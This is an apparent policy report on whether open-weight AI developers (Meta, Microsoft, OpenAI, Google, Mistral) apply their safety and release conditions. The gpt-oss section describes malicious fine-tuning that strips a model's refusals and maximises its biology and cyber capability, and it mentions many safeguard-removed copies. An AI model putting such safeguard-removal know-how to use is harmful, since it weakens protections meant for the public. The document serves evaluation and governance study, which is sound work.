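Meta may end a user's licence over any breach, and the user must then delete the model, according to a clause recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) also found that Meta's August 2026 edit to the Llama 3 licence page only updated web addresses, so the old terms still apply to that model.

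There is much less evidence that Meta has used these powers. Stanford CRFM found that Meta did not disclose how it enforces the use policy or how often. In its 2023 request to GitHub, Meta was enforcing copyright in a leaked model, not a rule about harmful uses.

The only later case on public record is poorly documented. By May 2026 the Heretic project had received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and removed its modified Llama models from its repositories, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post. The summary doesn't identify a breach. Meta might have objected to what the models could do, or to a breach of the licence's rules on names and attribution, such as the requirement to include a copyright notice when distributing copies of Llama 3.2.

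Meta appears to pursue some people who redistribute its models. It is unclear whether it has ever acted against anyone for using Llama to cause harm.

### The dispute over Meta's openness

Touvron and colleagues gave Meta's main argument for sharing models, which is that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. They pointed out that companies such as OpenAI tuned their chatbots in private, at great expense, which made it hard for others to study how to make models safer. Sharing also spares others from repeating the training, which took 3.3 million GPU hours for Llama 2.

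In the Framework, Meta added that outsiders can examine an open model themselves. This is a strong point. Anyone with suitable hardware can run their own weapons and cyber tests on Llama 4, which is impossible with a model that its developer keeps entirely private. However, they cannot simply repeat Meta's tests, because Meta had not disclosed the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, according to Stanford CRFM. Outsiders can also test the model only after its release, when it is too late for a bad result to stop it. Testing the model does not show them how Meta decided to publish it.

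The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, thinks Meta's Llama licence is too restrictive. It accused Meta of "open washing" in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, summarises the Initiative's two legal objections: the 700-million-user limit discriminates against certain companies, and the use policy against certain uses. Safety critics, by contrast, think Meta's conditions are too vague and too weak.

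Meta could not have satisfied both groups, because to meet the open-source definition it had to drop its use policy, the only safety condition that still applied to people after they had downloaded a model. It later moved a little towards each side. In its 2026 framework, Meta lowered the threshold from models that "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to those that "substantially contribute" to one. That year it also released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that Willison (2026), a software developer, called "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

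## Microsoft's WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice: releases withdrawn after publication

With Llama, outsiders had to work out from papers and model cards whether Meta had applied its conditions. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within hours. This case is much easier to judge because the team said publicly that it had skipped a required test. In September 2025 Microsoft also withdrew much of VibeVoice, an open speech generator, this time because of how people had used it.

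### What the WizardLM team published

The WizardLM team, a China-based group within Microsoft Research Asia, announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. The family had three sizes, 7B, 70B and 8x22B. The largest had 141 billion parameters and was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In its launch post, the team called it the best open-source language model in its internal tests of highly complex tasks.

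The Hugging Face user alpindale preserved the original model card in *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. The card lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, and reports that people comparing answers rated the largest model just behind a version of GPT-4. It includes no safety results, but that would not have alerted anyone at the time, since many other open releases also had cards full of benchmark scores with nothing on safety.

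Accounts of the launch date differ by a day. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), a summary of a report by the news site The Information, puts the launch on Tuesday. The model card gives Monday, 15 April, and OctoAI, a company that hosted the model, also placed the announcement on Monday.

### The missed test

The team explained the removal in a post on X on 16 April, which Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. The team said it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", which was toxicity testing. It said that its last release had been months earlier, that it didn't know the new process well, and that it was now completing the test quickly.

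According to Slashdot's summary, an employee told The Information that Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every AI model before publication, and that the board tested whether a model would carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. This may be the step the team said it missed. The team spoke of one missed item on a list, so it is unclear whether the board had seen the model at all.

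Under either account, the requirement to test counts as *shown not applied* to WizardLM-2 when it was released. The evidence is strong because the developer's own team admitted the lapse. The team didn't name the toxicity test or the score a model needed to pass, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the requirement was.

The launch post linked to weights on Microsoft's Hugging Face account, so the researchers were evidently able to publish under the company's name before finishing its checks. The checks seem to have depended on the team remembering to do them. Still, Microsoft's rule had some force, because the company withdrew a well-received release once it noticed the omission.

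Microsoft declined to comment to the technology site 404 Media, so if the team had said nothing, the public would have found little more than dead links. If nobody at the company had noticed the missing test, WizardLM-2 would have looked like an ordinary release. The lack of similar admissions from other developers is therefore weak evidence of how often they skip steps.

### The copies

Microsoft removed the model too late to contain it. On 16 April, the day after the launch, alpindale uploaded a copy of the largest version. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had also uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet.

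People were still downloading WizardLM-2 two years later. In one month in mid-2026, alpindale's copy had 9,808 downloads. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, has counted about 364,600 downloads of its copies of the 7B and 8x22B versions. These counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users is smaller.

Microsoft would have struggled to object to the copies as Meta did after the LLaMA leak, because an owner can't revoke the Apache licence's permissions at will. Microsoft might have argued that a team without approval had no authority to grant those permissions, but the copies stayed on Hugging Face for a long time, which suggests that it didn't pursue that argument.

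The 70B version may be an exception. Ollama offers no copy of it, and alpindale's page links only to a re-upload of the 7B version. Perhaps the team had announced the 70B model but not yet uploaded it. If so, the withdrawal kept only that model, which nobody had downloaded, from the public; the other two remained available.

### The re-release that didn't come

The team promised to run the missing toxicity test and then release the models again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. There is no sign that it did. In July 2024 the team posted about a new paper on its training methods and mentioned WizardLM-2 as an example, but did not mention its return. In June 2026 the team's original Hugging Face account, *WizardLM*, listed no public models.

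The one outside toxicity result is evidence against the obvious explanation, that WizardLM-2 failed the test. OctoAI tested the largest version, which scored 98.33, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on (higher is better). OctoAI was hosting WizardLM-2 and had a commercial reason to welcome a good score, and Microsoft may have used a harder test. Even so, a model less toxic than its freely available base seems unlikely to have failed badly on toxicity alone.

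On 26 April 2024 the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024), in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, wrote that the team seemed to have deleted all its models, including older ones. A missed test on WizardLM-2 would not by itself explain the deletion of older models. Microsoft might have been rechecking everything the team had published, or had a reason unrelated to safety. At least one older model, WizardLM Team's *WizardLM-13B-V1.2* (2023), was public in August 2026, so the deletion was either incomplete or partly reversed.

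Microsoft has not published the result of the test, which would be the most useful fact here. A pass followed by a re-release would have shown that the process worked despite one lapse, while a published failure would have shown that the test could stop a model. Without the result, the decision to keep WizardLM-2 offline after April 2024 falls under *cannot be told*.

### Phi and Microsoft's published policy

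Microsoft's next prominent open release was Phi-3, a family of small language models, on 23 April 2024, a week after the withdrawal. Microsoft published Phi-3-mini's scores on tests of harmful content and described how an internal red team had attacked the model, and it published similar material for Phi-4 that December. Both releases were much better documented than WizardLM-2. But the WizardLM team never identified the test it had missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the Phi models passed it. They also can't tell from the test scores whether the Deployment Safety Board approved the models.

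Researchers at the ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, tried to get Phi-4 and other open models to write Holocaust denial and explain how to make explosives. As with Llama 4, such outside tests don't show what the developer checked before release.

Microsoft set out formal thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. The framework tracks three risks in the company's most capable models: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It does not list toxic text or voice cloning, so it would not have required the toxicity test that Microsoft missed before releasing WizardLM-2, and it had little bearing on VibeVoice, the open model that caused problems for Microsoft six months later.

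### VibeVoice and the misuse Microsoft had predicted

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. According to the project's main page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech, such as a podcast, with up to four speakers. Users could give it a recording of a voice to imitate. The first model had a nominal 1.5 billion parameters, and Microsoft published a larger one within days.

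Microsoft knew how people might abuse VibeVoice. A surviving copy of the larger model's card, *VibeVoice*, restricts the model to research. It prohibits cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, whether for satire, advertising, ransom or bypassing voice-based security checks, and presenting generated audio as a genuine recording.

In the card, Microsoft also said it had built an audible disclaimer into every audio file, along with an inaudible watermark that lets others trace the audio to VibeVoice. It said it logged requests to detect patterns of abuse. But anyone can cut out a spoken disclaimer, and Microsoft's logging would not ordinarily cover downloaded copies. The watermark can help identify a fake, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

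By 4 September Microsoft had taken the repository offline. It restored the page the next day without the code and added a notice saying it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no examples or numbers. A copy of Microsoft's later documentation, titled *VibeVoice-TTS*, says the company disabled installation because of "widespread misuse".

Microsoft found misuse within eleven days of the release, even though it could monitor downloaded copies no better than OpenAI could with GPT-2. This suggests that the misuse was not hard to find.

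### A condition that later vanished

The GitHub user ivanrdg (2025) kept a December 2025 copy of the *VibeVoice* project page, with the earlier wording of the notice. Microsoft had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". This was an unusual release criterion because it set a condition for restoring a repository that had already been public.

No open speech model could meet this condition if it were taken literally. A developer can make misuse more difficult or help trace it, but can't be confident that misuse is impossible once other people have the weights and can change the software around them. Microsoft would have had to keep the code offline permanently or accept a weaker standard than it had promised.

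By May 2026, Microsoft had reworded the 5 September 2025 entry on its VibeVoice page to say that it had removed the speech-generation code. The entry no longer gave a condition for restoring the code, so readers who see only the current page cannot know that there ever was one. Microsoft had not broken the condition, because the code was still missing, but there is no way to tell whether it ever assessed the model against that condition.

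### What Microsoft restored

The withdrawal was also narrower than the notice implied. In August 2026, Microsoft still offered the initial model's weights on its Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, in the files from the first upload.

| Part of VibeVoice | Released | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for generating long-form speech | 25 August 2025 | Removed by Microsoft; volunteers keep copies |
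| 1.5B speech model | 25 August 2025 | Weights still available from Microsoft |
| Larger speech model | Late August 2025 | Disabled by Microsoft; others offer copies |
| Real-time speech model (0.5B) | 3 December 2025 | Available, with built-in voices only |
| Speech recognition model (7B) | 21 January 2026 | Available |

Speech recognition turns audio into text, so it carries little risk of impersonation. For the real-time model, Microsoft changed what it published. To imitate a new voice, VibeVoice first has to convert a recording into numbers that represent the voice, using a component called the acoustic tokenizer. A copy of the real-time model's card, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, says the company left this component out so that users couldn't add their own voices. Microsoft supplied ready-made voices instead and asked anyone who needed a different one to contact the team.

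Omitting the component is a stronger safeguard than the disclaimer and watermark, which the card also lists, because a downloader would have to rebuild the missing part or adapt one from elsewhere. The card no longer mentions logging requests, and it adds a ban on tampering with the safeguards.

Somebody who wants to clone a voice can download the 1.5B weights from Microsoft and get the code from volunteers, so they don't need to defeat the real-time model's protections. The precaution keeps the newer model from making matters worse, but it does nothing about the older one.

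### What a withdrawal can still do

Withdrawal works best on models that have not yet been released, such as future versions or a size that the developer has announced but not uploaded. It also removes the official instructions and support, which probably puts off some casual users, though neither case offers a good measure of how many. One copy of the larger VibeVoice model had only three downloads in a month, but users may have gone instead to Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a copy that works with a standard software library.

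Taking down the official copy also makes it harder for users to check whether somebody has tampered with other copies, and the developer loses the page where it could post a warning or a corrected version. ethanc8 warned that the listed WizardLM copies might not be identical to the originals. With VibeVoice, Microsoft partly avoided these problems by keeping the project page up.

Microsoft still offers voice cloning. In October 2026 it launched MAI-Voice-2.1, which can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio and includes consent checks, according to 李's report *微软上新三款语音AI模型* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Microsoft sells this model as a hosted service, so it keeps the control it gave up with VibeVoice.

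## OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025: two delays and a worst-case test

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both are text-only reasoning models, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters respectively. OpenAI had postponed the release twice. It had also fine-tuned the larger model for misuse, to estimate how dangerous others could make it, and it published the method and many of the results.

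### From announcement to release

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Announced an open-weight model for "the coming months" | It wanted developers' views on how to make the model useful |
| June | Moved the release from the end of June to later in the summer | The research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time |
| 11 July | Postponed the release again, a week before the planned launch, with no new date | It needed more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas |
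| 5 August | Released both models | Even after hostile fine-tuning, the larger model was below OpenAI's danger threshold and added little to what open models could already do |

OpenAI had publicly committed to testing well before the release. In a March 2024 submission to a US government agency, it called for tests with hostile fine-tuning (OpenAI, 2024). A year later, chief executive Sam Altman announced the model and promised to evaluate it under the company's safety framework. He also promised "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*). His colleague Johannes Heidecke said OpenAI would not release a model that might pose catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder.

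The June delay has no bearing on release criteria, because Altman attributed it to research progress that he called "very worth the wait", as The Decoder reported. The July delay is more relevant, because Altman and his colleague Aidan Clark both justified it by saying that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights after release, according to Gizmodo and The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

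OpenAI has not dated the individual tests, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it did in the 25 days after 11 July. Two details hint that the safety work was real. OpenAI had asked outside reviewers for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which would roughly fit into the delay. It also expanded its comparisons to include two rival models that came out during the testing. But the changes OpenAI reported making in response to reviewers were to its tests and paper, not to the model's behaviour.

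### What would have counted as "High"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, dates from 15 April, almost four months before the release. It tracks three kinds of capability and defines a "High" level for each:

- **Biology and chemistry:** the model gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.
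- **Cybersecurity:** the model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- **AI self-improvement:** the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

The framework lists releasing weights among the changes that can bring a model within its scope. It mentions fine-tuning as a way to test such a model, but only as an example in brackets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

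The framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated High once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its suggested safeguards against malicious users are monitoring, limiting access to trusted people, and refusals that withstand attack. None of these would work on weights that anyone can download and retrain, so a High rating would in practice have kept the gpt-oss weights private.

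The one exception is that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not need this exception for gpt-oss because it rated the model below High.

### The worst-case test

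*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b using a method called malicious fine-tuning. Earlier developers had usually reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how it would behave after someone deliberately altered it.

OpenAI trained the model further so that it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. It also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and another in cybersecurity, using exercises in which the model breaks into practice systems. OpenAI assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

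OpenAI then compared the altered models with o3, one of its most capable closed models. Its Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework, had already placed o3 below High in all three categories, according to OpenAI's o3 report. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High.

OpenAI's safety paper also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models in biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. But Fortune (2025) reported that on release day OpenAI declined to benchmark gpt-oss's general performance against Chinese open models.

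The table combines results for the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b from the paper and OpenAI's model card. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran its tests together with OpenAI.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | About equal to all three | Above a baseline of about 20% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
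| Errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below a baseline of 54% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Significantly above all three | Below a baseline of 36.4% |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 | No overall baseline |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 points lower | Not compared | No baseline |
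| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared | No baseline |

The paper and the card report different results on tacit knowledge, where o3 ranks first in the card. The results may differ because the paper's tests used a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card's used the released one.

### How well the results support the decision

OpenAI gave two main findings in favour of releasing gpt-oss-120b. The model stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and it did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

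The evidence for the first finding is strongest in cybersecurity. No model completed an attack on the simulated networks without help, although OpenAI expected a human professional could complete all of them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises.

The fine-tuned model came closer to the High threshold in biology, where it roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, described o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on the one about errors in published lab protocols. The argument that gpt-oss was below High therefore relied heavily on the model struggling to troubleshoot lab work, which OpenAI confirmed with a new test based on unpublished protocols.

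The second finding holds for most but not all of the biology tests. On unpublished protocols, even the ordinary gpt-oss was significantly better than all three rivals. But OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. This probably understated their abilities, so the real gap may be smaller than the measured one.

The second finding, that gpt-oss added little, would also have been harder to support if OpenAI had made its decision before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with only one open model, DeepSeek R1, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. The two newer models came out after SecureBio's analysis, and OpenAI found in its own tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

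### Did OpenAI fix the threshold beforehand?

OpenAI published the definition of High in April, but not the scores that would show a model had reached it. According to the framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, then judges the evidence as a whole.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria and considered the request highly urgent. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. It may well have fixed them before seeing the results, but outsiders have no evidence of this beyond OpenAI's own statement.

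The model card does give one of these figures. On the new test of unpublished protocols, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. But it added this test after reviewers asked for more checks on lab troubleshooting, and it published the threshold together with the results.

The written definitions are also open to interpretation. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the High threshold for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague" and adds that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work.

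### The outside reviewers

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the fine-tuning method. They saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. They also questioned the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI limited the review to improving the tests, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

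According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on correcting lab protocols, updated an old virology test, separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability, and stated its assumptions about attackers more clearly. It declined three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | Why OpenAI declined |
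|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and choose the best one, in all the tests | It had partly tried this already and expected little further gain |
| Remove the published-protocol test from the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test measured something that the others missed |
| Estimate how far open models could fill in for closed models that refuse | Closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

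Removing the published-protocol test could have made a High rating more likely, because it was the one biology test on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI's reason for keeping it is sensible, because a model that can't correct a failed experiment is less useful to a novice. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI combines the scores, so they can't tell whether this test alone kept gpt-oss below High.

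METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The ninth may be the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly met.

METR's account was not fully independent either. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of the threshold criteria, the subject on which OpenAI had disclosed least. METR made the edit, disclosed it, and said its conclusions had not changed.

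### Could gpt-oss have failed?

ChatGPT agent provides the best evidence that OpenAI's threshold could stop an open-weight release. OpenAI released this hosted system in July 2025, shortly after announcing the second delay, and treated it as High in biology. Under the framework, OpenAI could hardly have released an open-weight model with the same rating.

Even so, no test result would have stopped the release automatically. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the framework more broadly. The framework does leave leadership a lot of discretion, but for gpt-oss, OpenAI reported that it followed the process and that the advisory group found the model to be below High.

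The requirement to test a maliciously fine-tuned model therefore counts as *shown applied*. OpenAI published it in advance, ran the test and documented the results. The High threshold also counts as *shown applied*, because its written definition predated the release, covered the model and was strict enough that another OpenAI product reached it. This verdict covers only the published definition, since outsiders can't check OpenAI's internal scores.

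The marginal-risk condition falls under *cannot be told*. Before the release, OpenAI had not said how far ahead of other open models gpt-oss would have to be for the company to withhold the weights. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release, but it might have released the model even with a larger difference, as long as the model was still below High.

### What the test left out

OpenAI did not run the worst-case test for AI self-improvement. It argued that gpt-oss was far from High and that a little more training would not change that. As a partial check, it tested the ordinary model and a version without refusals on software and research tasks, and found both below High. Skipping the worst-case test seems reasonable for a model of this size, but it would be harder to defend for a more capable one.

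In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, so the worst-case test did not cover mass-produced propaganda, one of the company's main worries about GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by monitoring its products, but it can't monitor downloaded copies.

The test may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and fairly simple tools, and that most of their tests were harmless substitutes for real tasks. They did not retrain the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities.

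OpenAI can fairly reply that it used its best internal training methods, which few attackers could match, and that additional attempts to improve the cybersecurity model gained no more than four percentage points. But those were its best methods in 2025, and people can keep applying newer ones to the same weights. METR also points out that OpenAI's assumptions excluded attackers with larger budgets, as well as legitimate companies that might retrain the model extensively for biology and publish the result.

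Since the release, people have published hundreds of gpt-oss versions with the safeguards removed, according to Özcan and colleagues. This does not contradict OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI had already assumed in its test that people would remove the refusals.

### Is marginal risk a good criterion?

The case for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not otherwise cause. If an attacker can download Kimi K2 and get the same help, keeping gpt-oss private protects almost nobody, but it deprives researchers and businesses of a useful model and perhaps leaves them with one whose developer tested it less. Wallace and colleagues add that a developer can do little about open weights after release, which is why they relied more on the comparison with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

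Zhang notes that measuring the difference requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that test scores also leave out practical advantages, such as how easily people can run or fine-tune a model. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller version can run with 16 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with the same scores needs much more expensive hardware, releasing gpt-oss makes those abilities available to more people.

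Relative thresholds can rise as rival models become more capable. OpenAI's High threshold for biology limits this because it compares models with the tools of 2021. Marginal risk works best as an addition to a fixed limit like this one. On its own, it could justify releasing a very dangerous model because a slightly less dangerous one was already public.

### Later open weights

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned to classify content under rules the user supplies. The framework did not necessarily require a new worst-case test, because a fine-tuned version of a model already rated below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI could therefore rely on its August findings, and the release alone does not show that it repeated the test.

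OpenAI would face a harder decision about releasing a future open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the Astra model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the level above High. In 2024, OpenAI had suggested that if an open model posed severe risks, making its release safer might depend on strengthening society's defences, for example by giving critical infrastructure operators early access. It has not said how strong those defences would need to be before it released the weights of a High-rated model.

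## Google, Mistral and xAI after the Seoul commitments

OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a threshold it had published almost four months earlier. It had promised in May 2024 to set such thresholds, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first, and METR counts four more that joined later. Google, Mistral and xAI were among the original sixteen, and all three publish model weights.

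### What the companies promised

According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
- deploy a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds
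- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
- publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025

The thresholds were supposed to be clear enough for somebody to assess whether a model had crossed them.

The commitments mention model weights only in a provision on securing unreleased ones. They have no separate rule for publishing weights, but publishing a model is a way of deploying it, so the general rules should apply. Signatories also agreed to consider how well their safeguards work where people will use the model, which for an open-weight model includes the computers of people who have removed those safeguards.

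The Seoul commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can comply and still publish many models without assessing them. Meta copied that definition of frontier AI into its own framework, with the results described earlier for Llama 4.

Signatories promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. In those cases they should still share details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A company that publishes no results may therefore have run its tests and shown the results to officials.

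Besides Google, Mistral and xAI, the original signatories that publish weights include Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, now called Z.AI. METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework and six without one, including Mistral and Zhipu. Z.AI has since co-written a framework with Concordia AI.

### Google's framework and Gemma

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework just before the Seoul summit, well ahead of the deadline, and has revised it several times. It built the framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One of these levels, in version 3.0 as METR quotes it, covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

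The framework also calls for security measures to keep unauthorised people from obtaining model weights. Offering a model's weights for download would defeat measures meant to protect them because the model is dangerous, so in practice a model at a critical level should stay closed, much as a High rating would have kept gpt-oss private.

Google is less clear about who would make that decision. It published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, this version allows Google to deploy a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Version 2.0 named councils that would approve Google's response plans, but version 3.1 doesn't identify the deciding body.

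Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it reported that it had tested whether the model could help people make harmful substances, because the model's science skills were stronger, and that the results indicated a low risk. It tested the model's knowledge of weapons of mass destruction mostly with multiple-choice questions. Google ran its content-safety tests without filters, which suits open weights. But its testing was less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, because multiple-choice questions don't measure what an attacker could train a model to do.

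Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to aicybr's *Gemma 4* (2026), fifteen days before version 3.1 of the framework, so version 3.0 was the relevant one. The largest model has 31 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page advertises the bigger sizes as "frontier intelligence", though that description alone doesn't bring them within the Seoul definition. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares the family with "larger, frontier open models". Google built Gemma 4 on research behind Gemini 3, its much larger hosted model, and can reasonably argue that Gemma is below the frontier.

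Google can also use its Gemini tests as evidence about Gemma, since a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one. Google described this kind of reasoning when it launched Gemma 3. The inference is sound only if the stronger model was below the critical level with its safeguards off.

Nothing in this record contradicts Google's framework. Google tested Gemma 3 for one of the dangers the framework covers, and may well have done the same or more for Gemma 4. But it is unclear whether the framework covered either model, and Google has not identified the body that would have had to approve them. We therefore cannot tell whether Google applied its thresholds to Gemma.

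### Gemma's change of licence

Google's licence terms are much easier to check. Earlier Gemma models had a custom licence that restricted commercial use and content, according to WaveSpeed's *What Is Google Gemma 4?*. Google says in its *ShieldGemma model card*, which describes a safety filter built on Gemma, that Gemma models are subject to its prohibited-use policies. Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card.

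Google dropped its conditions on what people do with Gemma when it released a more capable version. This probably reduced safety only slightly, since a licence would not have stopped someone planning a crime. But Google gave up a legal ground for acting against a company that openly misused Gemma. Any remaining protection has to come from the model itself and from the decision whether to release it.

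### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral, a French company, promised to publish a framework by the February 2025 summit but did not. The Future of Life Institute still found none when it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the promise counts as *shown not applied*.

Mistral may still have done some testing. It may have an internal policy, or have shared results with the French government. The Institute also sent the nine companies a survey in which they could describe such work. Five returned it, including Google DeepMind, but Mistral and xAI did not.

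The promise to publish a framework applied to every organisation that signed. Mistral could argue that it had no frontier models to assess, which might excuse it from testing a particular model but not from publishing a framework.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been openly sceptical of the risks such frameworks address. The Institute quotes him as saying that warnings about extreme AI risks are often "distraction tactics" and that the discussion of existential risk has little scientific evidence behind it. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). These are arguments against the premise of the Seoul commitments, which Mistral had signed.

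Mistral meanwhile kept publishing weights. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, and the coding model Devstral 2 under a modified MIT licence. It later published Mistral Medium 3.5 and, in October 2026, Mistral Large 4. When at least the two December models came out, Mistral had promised a framework but had not published one, so outsiders had no Mistral threshold to compare them with.

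### What Mistral disclosed about safety

In *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, ConductAtlas interprets Mistral's documentation for that model as leaving much of the responsibility to the people who deploy it. This arrangement can work when a supplier hosts a model for business customers, but when the weights are open, the person deploying the model may be the one the safeguards are meant to stop.

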